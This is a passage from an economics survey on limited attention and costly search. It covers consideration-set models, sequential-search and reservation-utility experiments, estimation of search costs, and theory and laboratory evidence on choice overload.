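They call a Γ with this property an attention filter. Shoppers who look only at the three cheapest suppliers have one, and so does a satisficer with a fixed search order, since any unexamined option comes after the one that ended the search. The condition also holds for people who weigh the cost of examining options against the likely benefit. If they decided to examine only a and b out of {a, b, c, d}, removing d gives them no reason to examine c, which they could already have examined.

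Suppose the chooser takes x from a menu, but takes something else when y is removed. If they hadn't noticed y, removing it would have left their consideration set, and therefore their choice, unchanged. So they noticed y and still took x, which means they prefer x to y.

Consider a chooser who takes x from {x, y, z}, x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}. These choices violate the weak axiom. Removing y from the full menu changes the choice from x to z, so the chooser prefers x to y. The choices don't settle where z belongs. Here are two of the possible explanations:

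| Preference, best first | Noticed in {x, y, z} | In {x, y} | In {y, z} | In {x, z} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z, x, y | x, y | x, y | y | x, z |
| x, y, z | x, y, z | x, y | y, z | z |

A chooser who takes x from {x, y, z} and z from {x, z} has made at least one mistake, but the observer can't tell where. The first choice was a mistake if z is better than x, and the second was a mistake if x is better than z.

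The conclusion changes if crowding makes people overlook options, so that anything they notice in a large menu they would also notice in a smaller menu that contains it. The chooser noticed x in {x, y, z}, so they also noticed it in {x, z}, where they took z. They must prefer z to x, so choosing x from the full menu was a mistake. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) fits both restrictions on attention to a cycle like this one. Its example of the crowding explanation ranks y above x, which is impossible with an attention filter.

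The attention filter is also a weak restriction when there are few options. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that choices fit their model exactly when the preferences inferred by removing options contain no cycle. This condition is equivalent to a weaker version of the weak axiom, which applies only when removing an option changes the choice. With three options, only removals from the full menu can reveal a preference, so every inferred preference favors the option chosen from that menu. No cycle can arise, and all 24 possible patterns of choice fit the model, including the 18 that violate the weak axiom. With a fourth option, w, the inferred preferences can contradict each other. Suppose that removing y from {x, y, z} changes the choice from x to z, and removing x from {w, x, y} changes it from y to w. The first change implies that x is better than y, and the second implies the reverse.

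Luce and Raiffa's diner, who orders tartare instead of chicken only when frog legs are also on the menu, fits the model too. Under the model, the diner overlooked either the tartare on the short menu or the chicken on the long one. In the original story, the diner noticed every dish and learned from the menu itself. Masatlioglu and colleagues exclude this case when they argue that rational choosers have attention filters.

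If choices satisfy the weak axiom, removing an unchosen option never changes the choice, so the method reveals no preferences. The fixed-order satisficer shows why this caution is justified.

Masatlioglu and colleagues compare their approach with a rule for judging welfare that Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009. Under this rule, y is better than x if the chooser sometimes takes y when x is available and never takes x when y is available. The rule can fail when the chooser doesn't examine every option. One example is a shopper who visits only the first aisle of a supermarket. That aisle has room for only two of the products t, x, y and z. The shop always puts y and z there if it has them. It can't fit x beside y, and it puts t there only if space is left over. The shopper likes t best, then x, z and y.

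With everything in stock, the first aisle holds y and z, and the shopper takes z. When y sells out, x moves into the first aisle and the shopper takes x. When z sells out as well, t moves up and the shopper takes t. The shopper never takes x while y is in stock, so the 2009 rule ranks y above x. Under the attention-filter method, the two changes in choice imply that z is better than y and x is better than z, so the method correctly ranks x above y.

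### Attention by chance

Real people often choose differently from the same menu on different days. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, explain this by making attention random while keeping preferences fixed. The chooser notices option a with probability γ(a), independently of the other options, and takes the best option they notice. If they notice nothing, they get the default. The probability of choosing a from menu A is therefore

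p(a, A) = γ(a) × the product of (1 − γ(b)) over every b in A that is better than a.

In an example from Manzini and Mariotti's 2012 draft, a is better than b and b is better than c, but the chooser notices them with probabilities 4/9, 1/2 and 9/10. The formula gives these choice probabilities, in per cent:

| Menu | a | b | c | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 44.4 | 27.8 | 25.0 | 2.8 |
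| {a, b} | 44.4 | 27.8 | – | 27.8 |
| {a, c} | 44.4 | – | 50.0 | 5.6 |
| {b, c} | – | 50.0 | 45.0 | 5.0 |

The chooser takes c more often than a when those are the only two options, though c is the worst of the three, so choice frequency is not a reliable guide to preference. An observer can instead infer the ranking from what happens when an option is removed. When b is removed from the full menu, the share of c doubles from 25 to 50 per cent, because noticing b had sometimes kept the chooser from taking c. This shows that b is better than c. The share of a doesn't change, which shows that b is worse than a.

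The observer can also recover the attention probabilities. If the data include menus with a single option, γ(a) is how often the chooser takes a over the default. With at least three options, the default shares from pairs are enough:

γ(a) = 1 − √(p(default, {a, b}) × p(default, {a, c}) / p(default, {b, c})).

The table gives 1 − √(0.278 × 0.056 / 0.05), which is 4/9 apart from rounding. An observer who knows both the preference and the attention probabilities can calculate how often the chooser misses the best of the three options, which here is 56 per cent of the time.

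All this assumes that γ(a) is the same in every menu. The 2012 draft proves that if γ(a) can vary freely with the menu, the model fits any data in which each option has some chance of being chosen, whatever preferences we assume. The assumption also conflicts with sequential search, where finding one good option reduces the chance of examining the others. A more flexible model by Matias Cattaneo and colleagues, which Dean summarises, assumes only that adding an option to the menu never makes a previously possible consideration set more likely. Under this model, if adding b raises the probability that the chooser takes a, then a is better than b. This is the attention-filter argument with probabilities, and it too reveals nothing about preferences if adding an option never raises the probability that another is chosen.

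Even a perfect fit doesn't show that the person made mistakes. Manzini and Mariotti point out that someone who notices every option but is only sometimes in the mood for *a* could choose with the same frequencies. One way to separate the two explanations is to imagine a waiter who brings a better dish than the one the person ordered. The person would be pleased if they had overlooked that dish, but not if they weren't in the mood for it.

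Satisficing in a random order has a similar problem. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, keep utilities fixed and let the search order vary. If the options are worth 5, 6, 8 and 9, the reservation utility is 7, and every order is possible, the chooser may pick either 8 or 9 when both are available, since either may be examined first, but always picks 6 over 5. In general, choice is random only among options that have some chance of being chosen from every menu that contains them. All other choices must look like ordinary maximisation.

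If the probabilities of the search orders don't depend on the menu, as when every order is equally likely, the model becomes a special case of random utility, the theory in which people examine everything and their preferences vary. By the earlier recipe, each search order corresponds to a ranking, so a random order is equivalent to a random ranking. Choosing 8 over 9 is a mistake under satisficing, but under random utility it means the person preferred 8.

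### Changing the cost while keeping the menu

One way to separate tastes from attention is to change how hard it is to examine options and see whether the inferred preferences change too. In *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) did this in an online experiment where 2,135 people on Mechanical Turk made 12,297 choices between lotteries. The experiment covered every possible menu. People had to solve a simple mental task to understand the lotteries. The task had three levels of difficulty, and each person faced all three. People could also take a default that was worse than the other options but took no effort to understand.

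The data pool many people, so some variation must reflect differences in taste. The researchers therefore allowed a mix of preferences in every model they tested. With all three costs combined, they rejected random utility but could not reject "logit attention", a model by Richard Brady and John Rehbeck. In that model, each possible consideration set has a fixed weight, and its probability in a given menu is its weight divided by the total weight of all the sets the menu allows. They rejected the much more restrictive Manzini–Mariotti model at every cost except the high one.

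Random utility failed only at the medium cost when each cost was tested separately. At that cost, adding an option sometimes raised the share of an option already on the menu, which can't happen if people examine everything and maximise. Random utility fitted well at the high cost, yet it led to misleading conclusions about preferences. The researchers rejected the hypothesis that a single distribution of preferences, with full attention, could explain choices at both the high and the low cost. The people and the menus were the same, so the difference is more plausibly in what people examined. With logit attention, one distribution of preferences could explain choices at all three costs.

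Using the logit model, Aguiar and colleagues estimated that 24 per cent of people may have chosen suboptimally at the high cost because they had not considered every option, compared with 17 per cent at the medium cost and 4 per cent at the low cost. These estimates also assume that people maximise expected utility with a standard one-parameter attitude to risk, which the data did not reject. The comparison across costs is stronger evidence of mistakes than a good fit at any one cost, because the test did not reject random utility at the high cost, where the estimated share of suboptimal choices was largest.

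## Do people stop searching where the theory says they should?

A searcher who knows how option values are distributed, and faces the same cost k for each look, should have a single reservation utility. It should be lower when looking is harder, but it should not depend on menu size or change during the search. Testing this requires options whose values the experimenter knows but the chooser has to work out.

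### Dollar amounts written as sums

Caplin, Dean and Martin gave New York University students menus of 10, 20 or 40 options. Each option was a dollar amount written in words as a string of three or seven additions and subtractions, because the students made almost no mistakes with plain numbers. The amounts came from an exponential distribution with a mean of about $4 and a maximum of $35, and the students saw a graph of this distribution before they started. Every round began with a worthless option selected.

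In the standard task, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit, and the experimenters paid them for their final selections in two randomly drawn rounds. The students missed the best option almost 38 per cent of the time, and their selections were worth an average of $3.12 a round less than the most they could have earned, a shortfall of 17 per cent.

Another 76 students did a version that recorded choice process data and paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment in the two-minute round.

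Under sequential search, every switch should go to a larger amount. Nearly 70 per cent of the students made more than 90 per cent of their switches in that direction. When choosing among 40 complex sums, students missed the best option in 81 per cent of rounds, but more than 80 per cent of their switches were still to larger amounts. They usually recognised a better option when they found it, and their mistakes came mostly from not finding it.

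Caplin, Dean and Martin estimated the reservation level by checking, after each selection, whether the student stopped or switched to another option. They assumed that everyone facing the same kind of menu had the same level, apart from random noise, and left out eight students whose switches were hard to distinguish from random ones. They also ignored rounds that ended on the best option, since a student who held it might have stopped searching or might have kept looking without finding anything better.

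| Menu | Missed the best (standard task) | Average loss (standard task) | Reservation level (choice process task) | Implied cost per option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 simple sums | 7% | $0.41 | $9.54 | $0.37 |
| 20 simple sums | 22% | $1.10 | $11.18 | $0.24 |
| 40 simple sums | 29% | $2.30 | $15.54 | $0.08 |
| 10 complex sums | 24% | $1.69 | $6.36 | $0.82 |
| 20 complex sums | 56% | $4.00 | $9.95 | $0.33 |
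| 40 complex sums | 65% | $7.12 | $10.84 | $0.27 |

The levels fall with complexity at every menu size, as they should if longer sums take more effort. But they also rise with menu size. For simple sums, the level is 63 per cent higher with 40 options than with 10.

The last column converts each level into a cost. With an exponential distribution of mean 4, a chooser who already holds r gains 4e^(−r/4) on average from one more look. At the reservation level, this gain equals the cost. The calculation ignores the $35 maximum and the random payment moment. The sums were equally hard in both menus, but the students behaved as if working out a simple sum cost 37 cents with 10 options and 8 cents with 40.

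Caplin, Dean and Martin suggest that the students may have been following a rule of thumb from everyday life. Shoppers usually don't know the distribution of values, and a large menu gives them more to learn from, so it can make sense to look longer. The students did know the distribution, but they may have kept the habit.

A fixed reservation level for each kind of menu correctly describes about 86 per cent of decisions to stop or continue with simple sums and 78 per cent with complex ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The dollar estimates of these levels are probably less certain than their standard errors of 10 to 20 cents suggest, because they assume noise of about a dollar, which is too little to produce so many exceptions. A fixed time budget fits worse than a reservation level. Students whose first selection was valuable stopped quickly, and those who switched most often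 took longest, whereas a fixed time budget would make them all stop at about the same time.

The recorded selections also show where people looked. About 53 per cent of the students worked down the screen from the top, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom. With simple sums, their selections were almost always better than everything above them on the screen. With complex sums, 42 per cent of their selections were not, so they were probably skipping some options. In another experiment, 21 students chose from menus that mixed sums of one to nine operations, and about half of them tended to take the simple sums first. This order follows Weitzman's rule, because the sums had the same prospects and the simple ones took less effort to examine.

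### A reservation level that should have fallen

The choice process task changes the incentive to search. As the round goes on, it becomes more likely that the payment moment has already passed, in which case further search earns nothing. Caplin, Dean and Martin write J(t) for the probability that search from time t onwards still counts, and q for the probability that one period spent on an option reveals its value. The optimal reservation level r(t) then solves

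E[max(z − r(t), 0)] = k / (q J(t)).

In the standard task J(t) is always 1, so the level is constant. In the choice process task J(t) falls, which has the same effect as a rising search cost. The level should therefore decline during the round and always be below the level in the standard task.

The theory predicts a large decline in the optimal level. The payment moment came from a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 5, which makes early moments more likely. If we stretch this distribution over the 120 seconds, J is about 0.53 after half a minute and 0.11 after a full minute. With exponential values of mean 4, each halving of J lowers the optimal level by 4 ln 2, or $2.77. It should therefore drop by about $2.50 in the first 30 seconds and by almost $9 in the first minute.

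The students' levels showed no such decline. To test for it, Caplin, Dean and Martin compared pairs of decisions. If a student stops with x in one round and continues past y in another, a fixed level implies that x is worth more than y. A declining level implies this only if the student passed over y at a later point in the round than they stopped with x. The experimenters knew the dollar values, so they could count the comparisons in which y was worth more. These made up 24 per cent of the comparisons for a fixed level and 32 per cent for a declining one. If students had been lowering their levels, keeping only the comparisons that allow for a decline should have reduced the share of errors.

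The prediction about the two tasks did somewhat better. Students also clicked on provisional selections in the standard task, although these earned them nothing, so Caplin, Dean and Martin could estimate reservation levels there too. The level was lower in the choice process task for four of the six kinds of menu, with the largest gap, $2.07, for 10 complex sums. For the other two kinds, 10 simple sums and 20 complex sums, it was slightly higher.

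Students in the choice process task also missed the best option more often than students in the standard task, in 43.6 per cent of rounds against 33.7 per cent when all six kinds of menu count equally. The time limit accounts for more than half of the gap, since 29 other students who did the standard task with a two-minute limit missed the best option 39.5 per cent of the time.

These students satisficed, but they didn't recalculate their aspiration level when the incentives changed. Their behavior is closer to Simon's original idea, in which a rough standard works tolerably in many settings, than to the optimal rule that has the same form.

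### Could it just be bad arithmetic?

People could also examine every option and still miss the best one because they got the sums wrong. Caplin, Dean and Martin fitted a model in which the chooser sees each amount with a random error and takes the one that looks largest. They let the size of the error differ between kinds of menu.

The errors would have to be very large. For 40 simple sums in the choice process task, the fitted error has a standard deviation of $3.54, although the average option is worth only $4. Even so, the model predicts too few mistakes. With 40 complex sums, it predicts that students miss the best option 44 per cent of the time and lose $2.48, but they actually missed it 81 per cent of the time and lost $8.30. For every kind of menu, errors of this size would also have made the students switch to worse options more often than they did. This is strong evidence that the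 students left options unexamined.

### Which option to examine first

When options differ, the searcher also has to decide where to look first. Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, in *Costly Information Acquisition* (2006), compared Weitzman's rule with a simpler one that they call directed cognition. A chooser who follows it picks the look with the largest immediate gain, as if each look were the last before the final choice. This shortcut does as well as Weitzman's rule when the options are identical, but when they differ it can get the order wrong, because it ignores the value of having a good fallback still to examine.

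In one of their games, a player could take $1 for certain or pay $1 to investigate either of two projects:

| | Chance of success | Prize | Weitzman's reservation value | Immediate gain from looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 0.09 | $21 | 21 − 1/0.09 = 9.89 | 0.09 × (21 − 1) − 1 = 0.80 |
| Likely winner | 0.76 | $10 | 10 − 1/0.76 = 8.68 | 0.76 × (10 − 1) − 1 = 5.84 |

The experiment had 129 participants. In five of its games, Weitzman's rule starts with the long shot and directed cognition starts with the likely winner. Directed cognition correctly predicted 63 per cent of first moves in these games, and Weitzman's rule 34 per cent. Only 11 per cent of participants followed Weitzman's rule from start to finish in all five, while 22 per cent followed directed cognition. In five other games, both rules prescribe the same first move, and 74 per cent of first moves matched it.

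However, the participants had little to gain from the better order. In the game above, starting with the long shot earns $7.11 on average, compared with $7.03 for starting with the likely winner. The same calculation gives differences of 2 to 10 cents for the other four games. The share of players who started with the long shot was highest, at 42 per cent, in the game where the order mattered least. So the experiment is good evidence that people don't calculate Weitzman's index, but it doesn't show whether they would find the better order if mistakes were expensive.

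### Stopping too soon

In many laboratory searches with explicit prices, people look at fewer options than they should. In *Cognitive Models of Optimal Sequential Search with Recall*, Bhatia, He and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why. In each round, participants faced 35 boxes, each holding between 100 and 999 gems, with every number equally likely. Opening a box cost between 1 and 50 gems, depending on the round, and a gem was worth one cent if the computer picked that round for payment. The optimal reservation level falls from 958 gems at the lowest cost to 700 at the highest.

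Two studies each had 46 participants in the analysis. Participants accepted a box below the optimal level in 53 per cent of rounds in one study and 60 per cent in the other, and searched too long in only 2 or 3 per cent. On average they opened fewer than four boxes, when following the optimal rule would have meant opening about ten. They lost only about a tenth of their possible earnings, since they also saved the gems they would have spent on opening more boxes. They seemed to use some kind of threshold, because in 86 per cent of rounds they chose the last box they had opened. If they had been opening a fixed number of boxes and taking the best, the last box would have been the best only about a quarter of the time.

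Bhatia and colleagues kept the optimal rule and changed what it optimises, adding three things:

- Risk aversion lowers the threshold, because the gems in an open box are certain and the next box is a gamble.
- An effort cost for each look, on top of the price in gems, lowers it too.
- Random error shortens searches even when the threshold is right. A person who wrongly continues can correct the mistake at the next good box, but a person who wrongly stops is finished. With a threshold of 900 and a one-in-four chance of doing the opposite of what the threshold requires, almost three searches in four would end on a box below it.

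With all three, the model's predictions of the number of boxes opened are off by an average of 0.34 boxes across cost levels in one study and 0.47 in the other. The standard model is off by more than six. The typical participant in this model is mildly risk-averse. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that people search optimally, given their tastes and limitations.

This conclusion depends on whether the added terms measure real tastes and limitations, which can't be determined from the fit alone. Risk aversion and effort both lower the threshold, so a model with only one of them fits almost as well, with a larger estimate for that one. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they could not accurately measure how much each contributes. The two can in principle be distinguished, because risk aversion has more effect when the search cost is high and effort has more effect when it is low.

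Other evidence on the two terms, effort cost and risk aversion, is mixed. In one study the boxes showed a number and in the other a picture of piled gems. The estimated effort cost was about twice as high with pictures, which makes sense if pictures are harder to read. The evidence for risk aversion is weaker. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Daniel Schunk and Joachim Winter, who measured people's risk aversion with lotteries and found no relationship with how they searched. People's attitudes to risk may differ between tasks, but then lottery choices can't be used to check whether risk aversion explains search. McGee (2023), in *Gender Differences in Reservation Wages in Search Experiments*, found that women set reservation wages 14 to 18 per cent lower than men. Early in the search, the women's reservation wages were too low even after allowing for their risk preferences,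 while the men's were not, so risk aversion can't fully explain the women's choices.

### Standards that fall while people wait

Caplin, Dean and Martin found that people's reservation level stayed constant when it should have fallen. In Brown, Flinn and Schotter's *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market* (2009), subjects lowered their reservation wage, the lowest wage they would accept, when they should have kept it constant. They sat at a screen while job offers arrived at random times. Before seeing each offer, they typed in their reservation wage, and the computer accepted the offer for them if it was higher. The best reservation wage was constant because their prospects didn't change during a search.

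The subjects' very first reservation wages averaged 102 per cent of the optimum. In searches with at least two offers, they lowered their reservation wage by an average of 4.16 experimental dollars between the first offer and the one they accepted. This figure measures the change within each person's search. An average over everyone still searching would be misleading, because people with low standards accept early and drop out of it.

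Learning that the offers were worse than expected seems to explain little of the fall in people's reservation wages. When the same subject started a new search with the same prospects, the reservation wage went back up by nearly as much as it had fallen. A person who had learned that the offers were worse would have kept the lower figure.

Brown and colleagues tested waiting and mounting costs separately to see which caused the decline. Some subjects waited for offers but paid nothing, and others paid for offers that came at once. Reservation wages fell in both groups. With waiting alone, they fell about as fast as in the original version and more than twice as fast as with costs alone. The result was much the same when the experiment replaced the discounting of later pay-offs with a risk that the search would suddenly end. In *Social comparisons in job search*, Fu, Sefton and Upward (2017)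 also report declining reservation wages, at similar rates whether people searched alone or could see how a partner was doing.

Brown and colleagues show that the standard model can produce a falling reservation wage if waiting becomes more unpleasant over time, because the rising cost makes it optimal to accept less. This may also be why the students who did sums instead of watching a clock behaved differently. But the experiment measured the fall in reservation wages, not how unpleasant the waiting was. If the cost of waiting can follow any path over time, it can explain almost any decline.

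### Does a fitted cost measure a cost?

Researchers usually estimate search costs by finding the cost that would make the observed behaviour optimal. To check whether this estimate reflects an actual cost, they need a separate measure of what it costs to examine an option.

In a second experiment by Gabaix and colleagues, 388 students chose among eight rows of ten boxes. Each box held a positive or negative number of cents, and students earned the total of the row they picked. The first box in each row was open, and students could click on the others to see them one at a time. The optimal plan is too complex for even a supercomputer to calculate, but directed cognition is easy to apply. Under this rule, a student opens the boxes with the largest expected benefit per box and stops when that benefit falls below the cost of opening one.

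In one part of the experiment, students had 25 minutes to play as many games as they liked. They could expect to earn about $7.50 in that time, and opening a box took about a second, so each box cost them 0.49 cents' worth of time. At this cost, directed cognition predicts that they would open 15.6 boxes a game, but they opened 26.1. To match that number, Gabaix and colleagues had to lower the cost to 0.18 cents. The model then explained 73 per cent of the variation in how often students opened boxes in different columns, down from 96 per cent. The fitted cost matches the average number of boxes opened because it also accounts for whatever else kept the students searching.

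Estimates from real markets have a different problem. They vary widely between products, even though looking up a price online takes a few clicks in each case. *Search Costs and Context Effects* (Karle, Kerzenmacher and colleagues, 2024) lists published estimates for online shopping of $1.35 a search for books, $8.70 for computer memory chips and more than $47 for electricity contracts. Electricity contracts may be harder to compare than books, though, and the people buying them may have less time.

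Karle and colleagues removed these differences by having people search for an imaginary product in up to 100 online shops. To see a shop's price, they had to copy a 16-digit code by hand, which took about a minute and a half. They kept whatever they saved compared with the highest possible price. Prices were uniformly distributed between $2 and $4 for one group and between $14 and $28 for another, and two other groups had price ranges in between. On the online work platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, 528 people searched at least once. At their usual hourly earnings, the time for each search was worth about 16 cents.

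At that cost, a person in the low-price group should accept the cheapest 40 per cent of prices and search 2.5 shops on average. A person in the high-price group should accept only the cheapest 15 per cent and search 6.6 shops. In fact, people searched an average of 2.9 shops in the low-price group and 3.5 in the high-price group, and the median searcher in both groups stopped after one. The standard model can explain this only if the search cost was 42 cents in the low-price group and $3.79 in the high-price group, even though searching took the same work in both.

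Karle and colleagues explain the pattern by how people perceive savings. A saving of $2 may seem large when prices range over $2 and small when they range over $14. They therefore divided each saving by the price range raised to a power, which they estimated from the data. The estimate was 1.14, close to 1, the value at which only relative savings matter. With this adjustment, the estimated search cost was roughly 20 cents in all the groups. A version in which people respond less to a saving when prices are high worked about as well.

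The pattern held up in several checks. It appeared on another online platform, and when each person searched for a cheap and an expensive product at the same time. Students at the University of Innsbruck searched more when prices were higher, but less than the standard model predicts. In another test, prices ran from $26 to $28 instead of $2 to $4. The possible savings stayed the same, but the standard estimate rose from 35 to 55 cents, so the price level matters as well as the range.

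Karle and colleagues also point out that the adjusted cost of about 20 cents is close to 16 cents, the value of the time a search took. This agreement is weaker evidence than the constancy across groups, because it depends on the unit of money. The formula divides savings by the price range in dollars, raised to the power 1.14. In the low-price group the range is 2, so the original 42 cents becomes 42/2^1.14, or about 19 cents. In cents, the range is 200 and the same formula gives about a tenth of a cent. The behaviour and its fit to the model are the same in either unit, but only the calculation in dollars gives a figure near the value of people's time.

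A fitted search cost can still be useful for prediction. Düll, Karle and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Search Cost Models*, varied what online searchers knew about the distribution of prices, estimated their search costs and used the estimates to predict how much people would search and what they would pay. The predictions were about as good when searchers lacked the information the models assume they have as when they had it. A model of fixed-sample search also predicted about as well as one of sequential search, although the set-up strongly favoured sequential search. An estimate can therefore predict well even when it comes from the wrong model of how people search, so good predictions don't show that it measures the cost of examining an option.

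## Can more options lead a costly searcher to choose worse?

A larger menu gives a searcher more good options to find, but also more poor ones to get through first. Researchers use the term "choice overload" for several ways large menus seem to leave people worse off, including lower satisfaction with the chosen option and less confidence in it. Those effects are hard to relate to a theory of choice, so economists often define choice overload more narrowly, as people taking the default more often when options are added to a menu. A person with no search costs would never do this, because extra options can only give them more reasons to leave the default.

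### A disputed effect

The best-known evidence comes from a 2000 study by the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery shop, with 6 jams on some days and 24 on others, and gave everyone who came to it a coupon for $1 off a jam. Of the people who stopped, 30 per cent bought a jam when there were 6 and only 3 per cent when there were 24. But more people stopped for the larger display, and some may just have been curious. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, therefore prefer to count all customers, including those who didn't stop. On that count, 12 per cent bought a jam when the display was small and 2 per cent when it was large.

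Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes failed attempts with jams in a German supermarket, with chocolates and with jelly beans. It also combines 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was virtually zero, but the results varied considerably between studies. A 2015 meta-analysis of 99 experiments by Alexander Chernev and colleagues concluded that overload does occur under certain conditions. It is more likely when the decision is difficult, the options are hard to compare, people are unsure what they like, or they are not committed to buying anything.

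Dean and colleagues argue that the usual test misses many cases of overload because it requires the share of people taking the default to rise as options are added. Under the standard model, that share should usually fall. If 12 per cent of customers would buy one of 6 jams, 88 per cent don't like any of the 6 enough to buy it. If tastes for different jams are independent, 0.88⁴, or about 60 per cent, would like none of 24 enough to buy it, so about 40 per cent should buy one. Overload could cut purchases from 40 per cent to 13 and the usual test would not detect it, because 13 per cent is still more than the 12 per cent who bought from 6 jams. Real tastes are probably correlated, which would make the expected share lower than 40 per cent, but it should still be at least 12.

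A better test uses many small menus. Suppose that 20 per cent of people leave the default when a is the only alternative, that the same is true of b and of c, and that 40 per cent leave it when any two of these are available. Then the people who would leave the default for a, for b and for c must be three separate groups, and at least 60 per cent should leave it when all three are available. If only 50 per cent do, there is overload, even though fewer people take the default from the full menu than from any smaller one.

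Dean and colleagues ran an online experiment with 1,832 people, who could keep a default of $3.50 or switch to one of up to 12 amounts written as sums. On average, people took the default more often from the small menus than from the full one, so the usual comparison would probably have found no overload. But they took it significantly less often from 15 of the 78 small menus than from the full menu. The lowest of 78 shares will be low partly by luck, but the researchers still found overload after allowing for this. People also took the default from menus with two alternatives more often than their choices from menus with one would predict, so the effect can begin with very few options. The same tests showed no overload in Aguiar and colleagues' lottery experiment, perhaps because its default was obviously bad.

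### Why constant costs cannot produce overload

In *Rational Choice Overload*, de Lara and Dean (2025) prove that the standard search model can never produce choice overload, even though larger menus take more work to search.

In that model, the search cost is constant and the chooser knows the distribution of option values, so the reservation utility r is fixed. Suppose the chooser picks something other than the default from menu A. Then the default must be worth less than r, or they would not have searched, and A must contain something better than the default. Now add options to A to make menu B. Because r hasn't changed, the chooser still searches. They stop only when they find an option worth at least r, which is better than the default, or when they have examined everything, including the better option from A. Either way, they don't choose the default. The argument works for any search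 order and any constant cost, so it also covers a population of people with different costs.

A standard searcher can still get a worse option from a larger menu, because they may stop at an added option that is good enough and miss a better one. But a larger menu never makes them keep a default that they would have given up when choosing from the smaller one.

### Three changes that allow it

De Lara and Dean show that overload becomes possible if search costs rise, if the chooser decides in advance how many options to examine, or if the chooser doesn't know the distribution.

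Each look may cost more than the last because people get tired, and the reservation utility then falls with every look. Suppose utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, the first look costs 0.02 and the second costs 0.18. The formula r = 1 − √(2k) implies that the chooser takes the first look only if the best option in hand is worth less than 0.8, and the second only if it is worth less than 0.4. If the default is worth 0.5 and the only alternative is worth 0.9, the chooser always looks at the alternative and takes it. If the menu also contains an option worth 0.3, then half the time the chooser looks at that one first, stops because the default is worth more than 0.4, and takes the default.

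A chooser who decides in advance how many options to examine, as in Stigler's model, can't extend a search that has gone badly. Suppose they always examine 6 options, and only one option on the menu is better than the default. They are certain to find it on a menu of 6, but on a menu of 24 they find it only a quarter of the time.

If the chooser doesn't know the distribution, they also learn about the rest of the menu from the options they examine. Suppose half of all menus are good and half are bad. In a good menu, each option is worth either 10 or 0 with equal chance, and in a bad menu every option is worth 0. The default is worth 6, and examining an option costs 0.8.

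1. Before the first look, the chance that an option is worth 10 is ½ × ½ = ¼. Finding a 10 would gain the chooser 4, so a look gains 1 on average. This is more than 0.8, so the chooser looks.
2. The first option turns out to be worth 0. This always happens in a bad menu but only half the time in a good one, so the probability that the menu is good drops from ½ to ⅓.
3. The chance that the next option is worth 10 is now only ⅙, and another look would gain 0.67 on average. The chooser stops and takes the default, even if the next option is in fact worth 10.

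The chooser gave up because the first option made the second look less promising, which can't happen in the standard model. A chooser who knew that each option independently had a one-in-four chance of being worth 10 would learn nothing about the second option from the first and would keep looking.

With a wider range of values, the chooser can have reason to stop after a very good or very bad first option but continue after a middling one. De Lara and Dean illustrate this with a search cost of 1/8 and normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of either 0 or 1. Suppose the two means are equally likely, the default is worth 1 and one option remains after the first. The chooser should then stop if the first option is worth more than about 1.6 or less than about −1.4, and otherwise continue.

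### Giving up or never starting

Two older explanations of choice overload don't rely on what happens during the search. One is decision avoidance, in which people find large menus unpleasant and stay with the default to avoid them. The other is inference from menu size, in which people expect the options on a large menu to be worse on average. A shopper might think that a shop with only six jams has picked the best ones. This inference makes less sense when an experimenter has filled the menu at random.

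In de Lara and Dean's versions of these explanations, the size of the menu affects whether a person starts looking, but the person's standard never falls during the search. Anyone who does start will therefore continue until they find something better than the default or run out of options. Overload comes entirely from people who never start. In the search models it comes from people who start and then give up. This gives several ways to tell the explanations apart:

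| Explanation | Why people miss a better option | Does it matter how late the first better option comes? | Do poor early options make people stop sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising costs | They give up | Yes | No |
| Number of looks fixed in advance | They give up | Yes | No |
| Learning about the menu | They give up | Yes | Yes |
| Decision avoidance | They never start | No | No |
| Inference from menu size | They never start | No | No |

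The difference also matters to anyone designing a menu. Moving good options to the top will lead more people to make an active choice if they give up partway, but the order makes no difference if they never start.

### An experiment that records when people stop

De Lara and Dean tested these predictions on 621 people recruited on the online platform Prolific. The options were again amounts written as sums. A default worth 6 points, or $3, was always visible at the top of the screen. The other options were hidden, and participants could uncover them only in a fixed order, with a delay of about three seconds between options. The menus had 2, 11, 16 or 21 options, including the default.

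The 307 people who completed the main version saw graphs of two distributions, one with generally higher values than the other. They knew that all the options on a menu came from the same distribution and that the two distributions were equally likely, but not which one applied. The other 314 people did a control version designed to remove any reason to learn. They saw a single distribution, the average of the two, and read in the instructions that the values already uncovered would not help them predict the rest.

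These are the results for menus that contained something better than the default:

| Options on the menu | Took the default (main version) | Never started (main version) | Took the default (control) | Never started (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 2% | 26% | 9% |
| 11 | 38% | 7% | 39% | 15% |
| 16 | 41% | 5% | 41% | 16% |
| 21 | 44% | 5% | 43% | 16% |

In the main version, people took the default far more often from the larger menus but were only slightly more likely not to start. The default share rose by about 32 percentage points, and failure to start accounts for about 4 of them. The 9 per cent figure comes from only 53 menus, but the gap is much too large to be plausibly due to chance. The differences between 11, 16 and 21 options were not statistically significant.

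The other results also suggest that people gave up during the search. When a menu contained nothing better than the default, people examined some but not all of the options in 59 per cent of cases with 11 options, 64 per cent with 16 and 70 per cent with 21. Decision avoidance or inference from menu size would have led them to examine either all of the options or none. People were also more likely to take the default when the first option better than it came later in the order.

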